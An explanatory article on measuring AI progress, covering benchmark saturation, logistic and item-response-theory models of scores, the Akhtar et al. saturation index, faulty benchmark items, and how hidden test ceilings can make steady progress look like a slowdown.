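# Benchmark saturation, task-suite ceilings and false slowdowns in measures of AI progress

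## How AI progress is measured and how a test can run out

Researchers track progress in artificial intelligence mostly by giving successive AI models the same tests and comparing the results. The tests range from school arithmetic to software projects that take a professional a full working day. The results rise when plotted against the models' release dates, and forecasters treat the slope as the speed of AI progress. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) note in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* that many companies building the most capable models have also committed to basing their safeguards on such results.

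Sometimes the line on the chart flattens. The models may be improving more slowly, or they may be improving as fast as before but the test has no questions left that are hard enough to show it. The chart can look the same either way, so anyone who wants to know whether AI progress has slowed has to check first whether the test has run out.

### Three measures of progress

The simplest measure is a score on one benchmark, a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule that researchers use to compare AI models. The score is usually the percentage of items a model gets right. GSM8K, for instance, consists of primary-school arithmetic word problems, OTIS Mock AIME imitates a hard American mathematics competition for school pupils, and FrontierMath contains problems that would challenge professional mathematicians. Scores on the same benchmark are easy to understand and compare, but they don't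 help compare models tested on different benchmarks.

A composite index gets around that difficulty by combining scores on several benchmarks into one number. The best-known example is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) from Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on trends in AI. Epoch AI uses a statistical model that estimates the capability of every AI model and the difficulty of every benchmark together, so a model from 2023 and a model from 2026 can be compared on one scale even if they have no benchmark in common. Epoch AI's *Methodology* sets the scale by placing Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150. These reference values are arbitrary, so a score of 155 is meaningful only in comparison with other scores. Epoch AI intends a gain of ten points to be equally impressive anywhere on the scale.

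The time horizon uses a more familiar unit, hours of human work. It comes from METR (Model Evaluation & Threat Research), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and is based on a task suite, which is a benchmark made of practical tasks, each with an estimate of how long a human expert needs. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. In one that Kwa and colleagues describe, the model has to pick out which of four files is a shell script, which takes a person three seconds. In another, it has to write a short program that converts data from one format to another (56 minutes), and in a much harder one, it has to make a tool that simulates financial trades run much faster (eight hours).

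METR pays skilled professionals to do each task and takes the geometric mean of their successful times as the task's length, so times of one hour and four hours give two hours. Where it has no reliable human time, it uses expert estimates. It then runs each AI model on the tasks several times and fits a curve that relates the model's success rate to task length. The model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve passes through 50%.

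METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains several points about time horizons that people easily misread. A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that would take a capable newcomer two hours, such as a freelancer who has never seen the project. An experienced member of the team might need far less time, and models usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. A thousand one-hour problems do not make a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could each solve one at the same time. The 50% success rate is an average over tasks of very unequal difficulty. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, and on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours it succeeded every time on roughly a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

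### Rates of progress

To measure the rate of AI progress, an analyst plots each model's score against its release date and fits a straight line to the points. The slope of that line is the rate, usually given as the gain per year. Analysts usually include only frontier models, the most capable at a given date, because a small, cheap model from the same month doesn't show what the best systems can do. Epoch AI includes only models that set a new record on its index when they came out. Its line through 13 record-setting "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, rises from 137.3 in September 2024 to about 162 in June 2026, a gain of 24.7 points in 21 months, or 14 points a year.

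Time horizons grow exponentially, so a straight line fits the raw hours badly. METR fits the line to the logarithm of the horizon and reports the slope as a doubling time, which is the time a measured quantity takes to double. If the horizon goes from one hour to eight hours in a year, it has doubled three times, so the doubling time is four months. In general, when the horizon grows from h1 to h2 over a period T, the doubling time is T divided by log2(h2/h1). At a steady pace, the doubling time stays constant even though each doubling adds more hours than the last, and a slowdown lengthens it.

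Every such rate is estimated from a limited number of models and test items, and a different selection would have given a somewhat different answer. A confidence interval expresses this uncertainty as a range, calculated by a method that would capture the true value in a stated share of cases, typically 95%, if the whole exercise were repeated many times. Kwa and colleagues, using models from 2019 to early 2025, estimated a doubling time of 212 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 171 to 249 days. That estimate is now out of date, but it is a useful example. At 212 days, the horizon grows 3.3-fold in a year; at the ends of the interval, it grows 4.4-fold or 2.8-fold. With a range that wide, a modest change of pace could easily go undetected.

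Kwa and colleagues obtained the interval by resampling the data 10,000 times and measuring the spread of the results. Each random sample left out some task groups, tasks and attempts and counted others more than once. They are more confident in the slope than in any one model's horizon, because an unusually easy batch of tasks raises the estimates for all models together and changes the slope little.

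Resampling can only redraw tasks already in the suite. If the suite has no task longer than a certain length, none of the 10,000 versions has one either, so when a line flattens, the interval cannot show what results longer tasks would have given.

### Latent capability and the logistic curve

No test directly shows how capable a model is. A score depends on both the model and the test, so 60% on a hard benchmark may reflect more ability than 90% on an easy one. Statisticians therefore assume that each model has a latent capability, which they can estimate from its scores but never observe directly. The idea comes from educational testing, where examiners have to compare pupils who sat different exams. Stanford AIMS Lab's *AI Measurement Science* urges AI researchers to adopt the same approach, because a model's average accuracy on a dataset reveals little about how its abilities carry over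 beyond that dataset.

Let c stand for a model's capability and d for the difficulty of a test item, both on the same scale. The logistic curve gives the probability p that the model gets the item right:

p = 1/(1 + e^-(c - d))

Here e is the constant 2.718..., and p depends only on the gap between capability and difficulty. The model's chance of success is 50% when c equals d, 88% when c is two units above d, and 99.3% when it is five units above. For a benchmark whose items are all about equally difficult, p is also the expected score. The curve is S-shaped, steep in the middle and almost level at the bottom and top.

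The logit of a score p is the natural logarithm of the odds of success, ln(p/(1-p)). For a score that follows the logistic curve, it equals c - d. A score of 50% has a logit of 0 and a score of 88% has a logit of 2. A model that climbs from 50% to 73% has gained one unit of capability, and so has a model that climbs from 95.3% to 98.2%, although the second gain looks much smaller on a chart of percentages.

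Epoch AI and METR both build on this curve. Epoch AI adds a separate steepness for each benchmark. METR uses the logarithm of the time a human needs for a task as the task's difficulty, instead of estimating difficulty from the models' scores.

The approach's weak point is its assumption that one number can represent a model's ability. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), who introduced the method behind Epoch AI's index in *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks*, call this an over-simplification. A model can be strong at programming and weak elsewhere, so its estimated capability depends on which benchmarks went into the estimate. A single number is still adequate for explaining what happens to scores near 0% and 100%, because the same difficulty arises for any ability being measured.

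### Ceiling effects and floor effects

If one model is five units above a benchmark's difficulty and another is seven, the curve predicts scores of 99.3% and 99.9%. On a test of 100 questions, both will probably get 99 or 100, and which one scores higher is a matter of chance. Yet the two-unit gap between them is as large as the gap between a model that scores 50% and one that scores 88%. This loss of measured differences when models score near a test's maximum is called a ceiling effect.

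A floor effect is the loss of measured differences between models that score near zero. Two models five and seven units below the benchmark's difficulty are expected to score 0.7% and 0.1%, so on 100 questions both may well get nothing right. The floor is higher on multiple-choice tests, as Ho and colleagues note, because a model that guesses blindly among four options gets 25%.

A model can score near the ceiling of one test and near the floor of another. In Epoch AI's data, the first version of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, scored 92% on GSM8K and 1% on OTIS Mock AIME. Llama 3-8B, a much smaller model from Meta, also scored 1% on OTIS Mock AIME, so the scores on that benchmark didn't show that GPT-4 was the better model, although it was about nine points higher on Epoch AI's index.

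*A benchmark is a sensor*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares a benchmark to a sensor that works only within a certain range. Each score measures capability with an error bar, which widens towards both ends of the range. In the post's example, a score of 50% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath would put a model's index value at 161.6, give or take 0.75, while a score of 95% would put it at 176, give or take 4. For simplicity, the calculation assumes that scores scatter equally at all levels. The post acknowledges that they scatter less near the ends, so the exact widths are not very reliable.

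This is also why nobody can simply build a test with no ceiling. If a benchmark has 1,000 questions of roughly the same difficulty, it will separate models very finely within a narrow band of capability and hardly at all outside it. If the questions range from very easy to very hard, the benchmark will last longer, but few questions will suit any particular model, and the results will be noisier throughout. Writing more questions helps with both designs but costs more.

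### Did the models slow, or did the test run out?

Suppose every pupil in a class scores 98 out of 100 on a mathematics test. The teacher can conclude that they have all mastered what the test covers, but not that they are equally good at mathematics. One pupil may have only just mastered the material while another could already pass a university examination, and the test has no questions hard enough to show the difference.

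The next year a new class sits the same paper, and again everyone gets 98, so the chart of results by year is flat. The new pupils may be no better than the old ones, or they may be a year ahead, and the marks would be the same either way. The paper was too easy to show any improvement, but that isn't evidence that there was one. The teacher can't tell whether the new class is better until she gives both classes a harder paper, on which at least some pupils lose a good many marks.

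AI evaluators need some tasks that a model can do and some that it cannot, to set a lower and an upper bound on its ability. METR's method depends on that mix, as the newsletter Understanding AI explains. But models improve within months, and each stronger model leaves fewer tasks that it cannot do. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's update of November 2026, reports both fast improvement and growing difficulty in measuring it.

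## What it means for a benchmark to be saturated

A benchmark is saturated when its results no longer separate the best models and those models score close to the highest mark it allows. If five models all score about 60%, the benchmark can't rank them, but it isn't saturated, because it still has plenty of questions that all five get wrong and a better model would score clearly higher. If one model scores 97% and its nearest rival 88%, the benchmark has little room left for higher scores, but it isn't saturated either, because it still shows which model is better.

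Researchers often use the word more loosely. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), a statistical study of 39 models and 14 benchmarks, counts a benchmark as saturated once scores pass 90%, and separately measures how much scores vary among models of the same period. Others treat the best score so far as the limit. In April 2026 Ofir Press, a co-creator of the programming benchmark SWE-bench, wrote in the Hacker News discussion *SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* that the benchmark was "now saturated at 93.9%", a score Anthropic had reached. He added that developers with lower scores still had room to grow.

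A third sign is that developers stop publishing scores for a benchmark. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) notes that GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 were released without scores for MMLU, a multiple-choice exam across many academic subjects, or MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. Several models had already passed 90% on MMLU. But a developer may also drop a benchmark to save money or avoid an unflattering comparison, so a missing score is weak evidence of saturation.

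### Four conditions that people mistake for saturation

A saturated benchmark is not always "solved", though people often call it that. SWE-bench Verified, for example, consists of 500 real problem reports from open-source Python projects, and a model passes an item if its code change makes a set of automated tests succeed. For METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers of three of those projects reviewed changes written by AI models and would have rejected many that had passed the tests. The review covered 95 of the 500 items and models no newer than Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, so current models may do better. It still shows that a model can pass the tests without doing work that the project would accept. If a benchmark is valid and covers a well-defined skill, however, scores bunched near the top may mean that the models have mastered that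 skill.

A benchmark isn't necessarily saturated when models reach human-level performance. If specialists average 65% on an exam, a model that scores 70% has overtaken them, but the exam can still rank models that score 75%, 85% and 95%. Models passed the human score on SuperGLUE, a collection of eight language-understanding tests, within 18 months of its release, according to Esposito and Zhang (2026) in *The Benchmark Ceiling*. Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues (2022) report in *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* that on many language benchmarks of that period, the top models reached their scores by exploiting quirks of the test data, and their skill did not carry over to other data. Scoring above humans on these benchmarks therefore didn't establish human-level ability.

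Contamination, the presence of test items in a model's training data, raises scores without raising ability. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified*, from February 2026, reports that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one, the tests check for an option called `edit_only`, which the task description never mentions. The model's written reasoning included the fact that the option had appeared in about version 4.1 of the software, which is in the public release notes. Contamination can push scores to the ceiling early, but it can also hide saturation. If one of two equally able models was trained on more of the test's source material, their scores will differ, and the benchmark will seem to show a difference in ability. OpenAI also found tests that reject correct solutions, which puts the highest attainable score below 100%.

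Stagnation, the condition closest to saturation, occurs when the best models are indistinguishable but score well below the ceiling. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) draw this distinction in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*. Their hard case is LiveBench, whose creators regularly update its questions to keep them out of training data. Its top five models were within 1.1 percentage points of each other at about 79%, leaving roughly a fifth of the marks to gain. A breakthrough can end stagnation, whereas it would hardly show on a saturated benchmark. In their slides on the paper, Akhtar and Reuel (2026) say this happened with the first version of ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, where a breakthrough ended a plateau.

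### An index of saturation

Akhtar and colleagues turn their definition into a number between 0 and 1, which they calculate from public leaderboards. They start with a benchmark's five highest scores, s1 to s5, written as fractions.

The next step is to estimate how much a score could vary by chance. For a test of n independent questions, the usual standard error of a score s is the square root of s(1-s)/n. Akhtar and colleagues replace n with a smaller "effective" sample size:

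n_eff = n^α, with α = 0.5 by default

With that setting, 1,000 questions count as about 32. They then calculate the standard error of the gap between the first and fifth models:

SE_gap = sqrt((s1(1-s1) + s5(1-s5)) / n_eff)

Dividing the gap by this error gives the normalised range R, and the index follows from R:

R = (s1 - s5) / SE_gap

index = exp(-R²)

If all five models have the same score, R is 0 and the index is 1. A gap of one standard error gives an index of 0.37, and a gap of two gives 0.02. Akhtar and colleagues call values from 0.7 to 0.9 high saturation, values of 0.9 or above very high, and values below 0.01 very low.

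If the best model scores 95% on a 1,000-question benchmark and the fifth-best scores 92%, the gap is three points. With α = 0.5, the standard error of the gap is 6.2 points, so R, the gap divided by its standard error, is 0.48. The index is then 0.79, which counts as high saturation. With α = 1, all 1,000 questions count in full, so the standard error falls to 1.1 points, R rises to 2.73 and the index drops to 0.0006, which counts as very low. The gap would also be significant in an ordinary test at the 95% level, where the threshold is 2.2 points.

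The verdict depends on α, which Akhtar and colleagues don't estimate from data. They chose a value below 1 so that the result would not depend too strongly on the size of the test. It makes sense to discount the nominal number of questions, since many may be near-duplicates and leaderboards mix scores from different test set-ups. But there is also a reason for adjusting in the opposite direction, because all the models answer the same questions, which usually makes the gap between two of them more certain than the formula assumes.

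The choice also matters for the benchmarks in the study. The first four columns below come from the five cases that Akhtar and colleagues work through. The last column uses the same formula with α = 1.

| Benchmark | Questions | Gap between first and fifth (points) | Index, α = 0.5 | Index, α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench | 1,000 | 1.09 | 0.99 | 0.70 |
| MATH-500 | 500 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.14 |
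| LiveCodeBench | 1,000 | 3.90 | 0.77 | 0.0002 |
| TruthfulQA | 817 | 6.70 | 0.55 | below 0.0001 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 2,500 | 11.40 | 0.22 | below 0.0001 |

Neither the default setting nor α = 1 sorts all five benchmarks correctly. Under the default, three of them have high or very high saturation. With α = 1, LiveCodeBench falls to very low and MATH-500 to low, although MATH-500 is clearly saturated, with its top five scores between 98.2% and 99.2%. Only LiveBench stays at the boundary of high, and it is the case of stagnation rather than saturation.

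### Sixty benchmarks compared

To choose benchmarks, Akhtar and colleagues reviewed 61 reports that large developers published between January 2022 and November 2025. They kept text-only benchmarks that appeared in at least five reports and had usable leaderboards, then added others to cover missing types, for a total of 60. A team of 23 researchers recorded 14 properties of each benchmark, such as its age, its size and who wrote the questions. On the default setting, 15 of the 60 had high saturation and 14 had very high saturation.

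Older benchmarks tended to score higher on the index, but the tendency was weak. Saturation was high in 42.9% of benchmarks less than two years old and 54.5% of those more than five years old, a difference that was not statistically significant. Akhtar and colleagues suggest that older benchmarks score higher because developers gradually tune their models to a fixed test. That is plausible, but their data would look similar if models had become better in general, since an old test has had more time to become easy.

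The study also tested six common beliefs about what makes a benchmark last, and most of them did badly:

- **Private test sets.** Benchmarks with hidden questions had much the same saturation as public ones. However, the paper counts only eight private benchmarks in one passage and four in another, too few to rule out a sizeable benefit.
- **Languages.** Multilingual benchmarks were less saturated than English-only ones, but also 16 months younger on average, which may explain the difference.
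- **Who wrote the questions.** Benchmarks written by experts were less saturated than crowdsourced ones of comparable age. This is the most encouraging result for benchmark designers, though the groups still differ in age, and MATH-500 is an expert-written benchmark with an index of 0.92.
- **Answer format.** Tests that require a free-form answer were about as saturated as multiple-choice tests.
- **Popularity.** Benchmarks with more citations were more saturated, but the link was no longer significant once the analysis took age into account.
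- **Templates.** Questions built from a fixed pattern made no significant difference, with 14 such benchmarks against 46 others.

Benchmarks with documented faults, such as wrong answers or leaked questions, were more saturated than those without. They were also 20 months older, and people have had longer to look for their faults, so the causes are hard to separate.

When Akhtar and colleagues put these properties into one regression, age and the number of questions had the most consistent effects. The effect of the number of questions is less informative than it looks, because that number is part of the index's formula. Scores of 95% and 92% give an index of 0.93 on a test of 100 questions, 0.79 on 1,000 and 0.63 on 4,000. This is reasonable, since larger tests measure more precisely, but it means the regression would have found some effect of size even if large and small benchmarks had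 identical scores.

### The missing ceiling

The definition has two conditions, but the index covers only the first, using the gap between the first- and fifth-ranked models and the error in that gap. Akhtar and colleagues treat the highest score so far as the ceiling, so the best model is always at the ceiling, whether it scores 99% or 40%. The second condition is therefore always true.

If anything, the formula gives a higher index in the middle of the scale than near the top for the same gap in points, because s(1-s) is largest at 50%. On 1,000 questions, scores of 51.5% and 48.5% give an index of 0.94, while scores of 95% and 92% give 0.79. This is right for measuring whether the models are distinguishable, because three points in the middle of the scale represent a smaller difference in capability than three points near the top. But an index of 0.94 does not mean that the test is nearly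 used up.

Akhtar and colleagues acknowledge much of this. They wanted an index that anyone could reproduce from a leaderboard without an outside estimate of the best possible score, which is rarely available. A perfect score isn't a safe substitute for that estimate, since some benchmarks contain faulty items. They write that a cluster of low scores does not mean that models have solved the task, and they call it "model-level saturation", a form of stagnation. They leave distinguishing real saturation from temporary plateaus to future work. These points fairly defend the index as a measure of how tightly the top models are bunched, but they give less support to the headline claim that nearly half of all benchmarks are saturated, since that count includes LiveBench.

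A more basic problem is that the index compares scores at a single date, so it can't show whether AI progress has slowed. If five companies release models that all score about 60%, and a year later each releases one that scores about 75%, the index is close to 1 on both dates even though scores have risen by 15 points. Competitors who use similar methods may well improve together like this. Conversely, one company could be far ahead and make no progress for a year while the index stayed low.

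A high index is therefore not evidence of a slowdown, but it isn't enough to dismiss an apparent one either. Suppose the top score on a benchmark has stayed flat for a year and the index is 0.95. If the top score is 98%, the test very likely has little room left to show improvement, and the plateau is weak evidence about the models. If the top score is 60% and most of the remaining questions are sound, the models have failed to learn to answer answerable questions, and the plateau should be taken seriously as a sign of a slowdown. Telling these cases apart requires an estimate of the ceiling that doesn't come from the models' own scores. Even the crude 90% threshold in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* helps, because it would have kept LiveBench off the list.

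The index also depends on up-to-date leaderboards. If developers stop publishing results on a benchmark, its top five scores and its index stay the same, whatever newer models could do. The five MATH-500 scores in the study all belong to models from 2025. Akhtar and colleagues list outdated and incomplete leaderboards among the limits of their study.

### An earlier map of flat curves

In the first large study of the subject, Ott and colleagues (2022) collected results on 3,765 benchmarks in language processing and computer vision from Papers With Code, a public database of research results, to see how the best score on each benchmark had changed over time. They named three possible causes of a curve that rises and then goes flat: the technology has stopped improving, researchers have lost interest in the benchmark, or scores have reached its ceiling. The second is easy to overlook. If nobody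 submits new results, the curve is flat even if models are improving and the benchmark still has room for higher scores.

Only about half of the benchmarks had results from three or more dates. Ott and colleagues used a clustering algorithm to sort 1,079 curves that had at least five record scores spread over at least a year. The algorithm grouped them by shape. The largest group, 460 curves, rose fairly steadily. Another 378 rose early and then levelled off, and 241 stayed flat for a long time before a sudden rise.

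Of the 619 curves in the two groups with a long flat stretch, 241, or 39%, later rose sharply, so not every plateau should be treated as a sign of an exhausted test or technology. The 39% is a rough measure of how often plateaus end, not a forecast for today's benchmarks. The researchers estimated that the database held only about a third of all record results, so some flat stretches may be gaps in the records.

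The algorithm sorted curves by shape alone, so it could not identify which of the three causes made any of the 378 curves level off. Ott and colleagues explain that a proper comparison would need a realistic floor and ceiling for each benchmark, set by hand, and that almost no benchmark had them. For their maps of progress, they measured each improvement as a share of the total rise from the first reported score to the last, so the best result so far served as the top of the scale, as it does in the later index. Four years on, the missing ceilings are still the main obstacle to telling saturation from stagnation across many benchmarks at once.

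### How the useful questions run out

Even a large benchmark may have few questions left that help compare the best models. In Esposito and Zhang's formal model, each question has a difficulty θ and each date has a frontier capability c. A question is most useful for distinguishing the best models when θ is close to c, and its value falls as the gap grows in either direction because of ceiling and floor effects. The benchmark's value is the weighted sum of its questions' values, with less weight on questions that have leaked more into training data. As c rises past the easy questions, they contribute less, and most of the remaining value comes from the hardest ones.

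Esposito and Zhang do not specify the exact shape of that curve, but the logistic curve implies one. In item response theory, the branch of educational testing that the logistic curve comes from, a question's information is p(1-p), where p is the chance of a correct answer. This is 0.25 when capability equals difficulty, and less than 0.01 when capability is five units above difficulty.

Suppose a benchmark has 800 questions of difficulty 0 and 200 of difficulty 4. A model with capability 0 scores 40%, and the total information is about 204, of which the easy questions supply 98%. A model with capability 5 scores 94%, and the total information is only about 45, of which the hard questions supply 88%. The 800 easy questions are nearly useless for comparing models at this level, and the estimate of the second model's capability is about twice as uncertain as the estimate for the first.

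This gives a better reason for using an effective sample size than the one behind n^0.5, because fewer questions matter than the test contains. But the number that matter depends on how strong the models are and how difficult the questions are, and a fixed power of n accounts for neither. It gives two benchmarks of 1,000 questions the same effective size even if one has 500 questions near the frontier and the other has ten.

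Esposito and Zhang explain what happens to a fixed set of questions, but they have no data on how quickly it happens and list this as an open question. Their data cover the pay of experts on micro1, a platform that recruits professionals for AI training and evaluation. Workers on the hardest quarter of tasks earned a premium over their usual pay that was about 28 percentage points higher than the premium for those on the easiest quarter. This supports their separate claim that people who can write very hard questions are scarce, so replacing worn-out questions becomes more expensive as models improve.

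SWE-Bench Pro is one example of how quickly scores can approach a benchmark's ceiling. OpenAI recommended it as a harder replacement after giving up on SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* reports that the best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, which used up most of the room above the early models' scores. Part of that rise may not reflect greater ability, since OpenAI has also audited the newer benchmark for flawed tasks.

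## How a ceiling makes steady progress look like a slowdown

A benchmark can make steady progress look like a slowdown well before it is saturated. If its items are all about equally hard, yearly score gains start to shrink once the best model passes 50%, even if models keep improving at the same pace.

People who infer a slowdown from such a chart usually assume that gains in score track gains in capability. If the best score rose by 15 points two years ago, 7 last year and 3 this year, they conclude that AI progress is slowing down.

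The first premise is a matter of record and usually true. The problem is the second premise, which has a weak and a strong reading. On the weak reading, a more capable model has a higher expected score, which is true of any decent test. The strong reading is that a point represents the same amount of capability anywhere on the scale. The conclusion compares gains made at different heights on the scale, so it depends on the strong reading, which is false near the ceiling.

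### One logit a year

Suppose a developer releases one model a year, each one logit more capable than the last, and tests them all on the same set of equally difficult items. The first model is three logits below the items' difficulty and the eighth is four logits above it. The logistic curve gives the scores in the third column below. The last two columns are for a faulty version of the test, discussed later.

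| Year | Capability minus difficulty (logits) | Score on a sound test | Gain (points) | Score if 6% of items are impossible | Gain after converting that score to logits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | -3 | 5% | | 4% | |
| 2 | -2 | 12% | 7 | 11% | 0.99 |
| 3 | -1 | 27% | 15 | 25% | 0.99 |
| 4 | 0 | 50% | 23 | 47% | 0.96 |
| 5 | 1 | 73% | 23 | 69% | 0.91 |
| 6 | 2 | 88% | 15 | 83% | 0.78 |
| 7 | 3 | 95% | 7 | 90% | 0.58 |
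| 8 | 4 | 98% | 3 | 92% | 0.34 |

The yearly gain peaks at 23 points and falls to 3. Someone who treats points as capability would date the slowdown to year 6, when nothing about the models' progress had changed. (In the first years the same arithmetic makes steady progress look like acceleration.)

The slope of the curve explains the pattern. Write x for c - d in the logistic formula, so that the chance of failure is 1 - p = e^-x/(1 + e^-x). Differentiating p gives

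dp/dc = e^-x/(1 + e^-x)² = p(1-p)

If capability grows by r logits a year, the score p grows at a rate of r × p(1-p). The chart shows only this product, not r itself. The score rises by about 25 points per logit at 50%, 10 at 88% and less than 2 at 98%, so its growth can fall by more than nine-tenths while r stays the same.

Scores that rise in a straight line near the ceiling therefore indicate acceleration. A model series that scores 88%, 93% and 98% gains five points each time, but the first gain is 0.6 logits and the second is 1.3. When progress is steady, the ratio between successive error rates stays roughly constant near the ceiling. In the table, the models fail 12% of items in year 6, 4.7% in year 7 and 1.8% in year 8, so the error rate falls by a factor of about 2.5 each year.

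Real benchmarks mix easy and hard items, so the slope of the total score is the average of p(1-p) over all of them. The mix spreads the bend over a longer period and can move it away from 50%, but the bend remains because the average must fall to zero as models master the last items.

### Why the last points carry so little information

The slope p(1-p) is the same quantity as an item's information in item response theory, and there is a simple reason why. Suppose a model improves by a small amount δ. On a test of n items, its expected score rises by p(1-p)δ. The score also scatters by chance, with a standard error of sqrt(p(1-p)/n). Dividing the first by the second shows how far the improvement stands out from the noise:

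δ × sqrt(n × p(1-p))

Each item therefore adds p(1-p) to the sum under the root, and the standard error of an estimate of capability is 1/sqrt(n × p(1-p)). With 500 items, the standard error is 0.09 logits for a model that scores 50% and 0.34 logits for one that scores 98.2%. To measure the second model as precisely as the first, the test would need about 7,100 items of the same difficulty.

The same noise can hide a real slowdown. If progress had halved in year 8, to half a logit, the model would have scored 97.1% instead of 98.2%. Scores in that range have a standard error of 0.6 to 0.8 points on a 500-item test, so the evaluators could hardly tell a halved pace from a steady one. If the pace had halved in year 5, the score would have been 62% instead of 73%, a difference that would have been easy to detect.

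### Converting scores to logits

The standard fix is to convert each score with ln(p/(1-p)) before fitting a trend. On the sound test in the table, this turns the shrinking gains of 15, 7 and 3 points back into a steady gain of one logit a year. The conversion removes the bend caused by the test's ceiling, but the larger error bars remain because it rescales the noise along with the score.

The conversion assumes that the top is at 100%. Many benchmarks contain items that even a perfect model would fail, because the answer key is wrong, the question is ambiguous or the automated check rejects correct work. The highest attainable score is then some lower value u, a hidden ceiling, and the expected score becomes

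p = u/(1 + e^-(c - d))

Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, fit a curve of this form to individual test items, adding a lower limit for lucky guesses. They define the upper limit as the chance that an arbitrarily strong model gives the reference answer.

The last two columns of the table show what happens when 6% of items are impossible, so that u is 0.94. A model at capability 3 scores 89.5%, which converts to 2.15 logits, and a model at capability 4 scores 92.3%, which converts to 2.49. A true gain of one logit therefore appears as about a third of a logit. The next full logit would appear as 0.16, and no model's score could convert to more than 2.75. An analyst who has made the standard correction still sees a slowdown, and may trust it more because of the correction. The distortion is much smaller at low scores, and up to about 50% the converted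 gains are within a tenth of the true ones.

If u is known, using ln(p/(u-p)) instead corrects the problem, and the gain from capability 3 to 4 is again exactly one logit. But a small error in u can change the result substantially. If the true ceiling is 94% and the analyst assumes 96%, the same two scores give a gain of 0.59 logits, an apparent slowdown. If the analyst assumes 93%, they give 1.64, an apparent acceleration. Using scores in this range therefore requires knowing the share of impossible items to within about a percentage point. Faulty items cause similar problems for time horizons measured at high success rates.

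### How many items are faulty

Six per cent is a realistic figure, and low by current standards. For *Are We Done with MMLU?*, the best-known early audit, Gema, Ong Jun Leang and colleagues (2024) had 14 experts check 5,700 MMLU questions, 100 from each of its 57 subjects. More than 9% of the sample had errors, or an estimated 6.49% of the whole benchmark after allowing for the unequal sizes of the subjects. In virology, 57% of the sampled questions had errors. The answer key to one of them, for example, recommends sending the American army to West Africa to prevent outbreaks of Ebola.

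MMLU is an old test, and the models in that audit date from 2023 and 2024, but the audit is still useful for showing how faulty questions distort comparisons. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B ranked 16th on the full set of virology questions, scoring 57%, but tied for first on the questions without errors, scoring 93%.

Harder tests have had more errors. Humanity's Last Exam (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) is a set of 2,500 expert-level questions. An early audit by the research company FutureHouse found that about 29% of the exam's chemistry and biology answers were wrong or misleading when judged against the published literature, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. The exam's reviewers had spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to fully check its accuracy.

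In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked all 2,500 questions. They passed 668 without changes, corrected 1,143 and left 689 unresolved. Some corrections changed only the written explanation, which isn't scored, and an unresolved question may be fine, so the 73% of questions that were corrected or left unresolved are not all necessarily faulty. The effect on scores is a better guide. Corrections to questions and answers raised the average model's score by 7 to 10 percentage points overall and by 30 to 40 points on the corrected items. GPT-5.2, for example, went from 33% to 43% overall. Comparing the two gains suggests that about a quarter of the text-only questions had a fault that affected scoring.

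Those corrections may be biased, because the team used answers from several AI models to find suspect questions and sometimes to propose repairs, though human experts made the final decisions. If the experts favoured the models' answers in doubtful cases, that explains part of the rise in scores.

The latest large correction is to FrontierMath. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* carried a notice that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. After human review, the June update corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the original 350, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. Expert mathematicians had written and vetted the problems, so careful authorship alone doesn't prevent a hidden ceiling.

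Hard tests contain so many faults partly because of how people build them. Designers who want a test that current models fail will often keep the items those models get wrong, and a model gets an item wrong when the answer key is wrong. If 3% of a pool of items have wrong keys, and a good model fails 10% of the sound items and 95% of the miskeyed ones, then 23% of the items it fails have wrong keys. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) estimates that about 41% of the labels are wrong in ImageNet-Hard, a collection of difficult images for testing image recognition. The five most accurate models make between 42% and 48% of their errors on images that the paper's audit flagged, so nearly half of their apparent room for improvement may not exist.

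### SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified was the main test of AI programming when its scores began to level off. The best score rose from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months before February 2026. To find out whether the remaining failures were due to the models or the dataset, OpenAI audited the 138 of the benchmark's 500 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task.

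They found serious faults in 59.4% of these tasks, or about 82. In 35.5% of the tasks, the tests were too narrow and required a particular implementation. One set of tests imports a function called `get_annotation`, a name that the task description never gives, so a working solution that uses another name fails. In 18.8%, the tests were too wide and checked for things that nobody had asked for. One task describes a single bug in a mathematics library, but its tests also cover two others that the original programmer fixed at the same time. Another 5.1% had miscellaneous faults. These faults remained even though three experts had reviewed each of 1,699 candidate tasks in an earlier screening.

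The 59.4% figure for faulty tasks covers only tasks that were hard for o3, though people sometimes quote it as if it described the whole benchmark. The 82 faulty tasks are 16.4% of all 500, which implies a ceiling of 83.6% if no model can pass a faulty task. With that ceiling, the rise from 74.9% to 80.9% is 1.25 logits, more than three times the 0.35 logits it would be with a ceiling of 100%.

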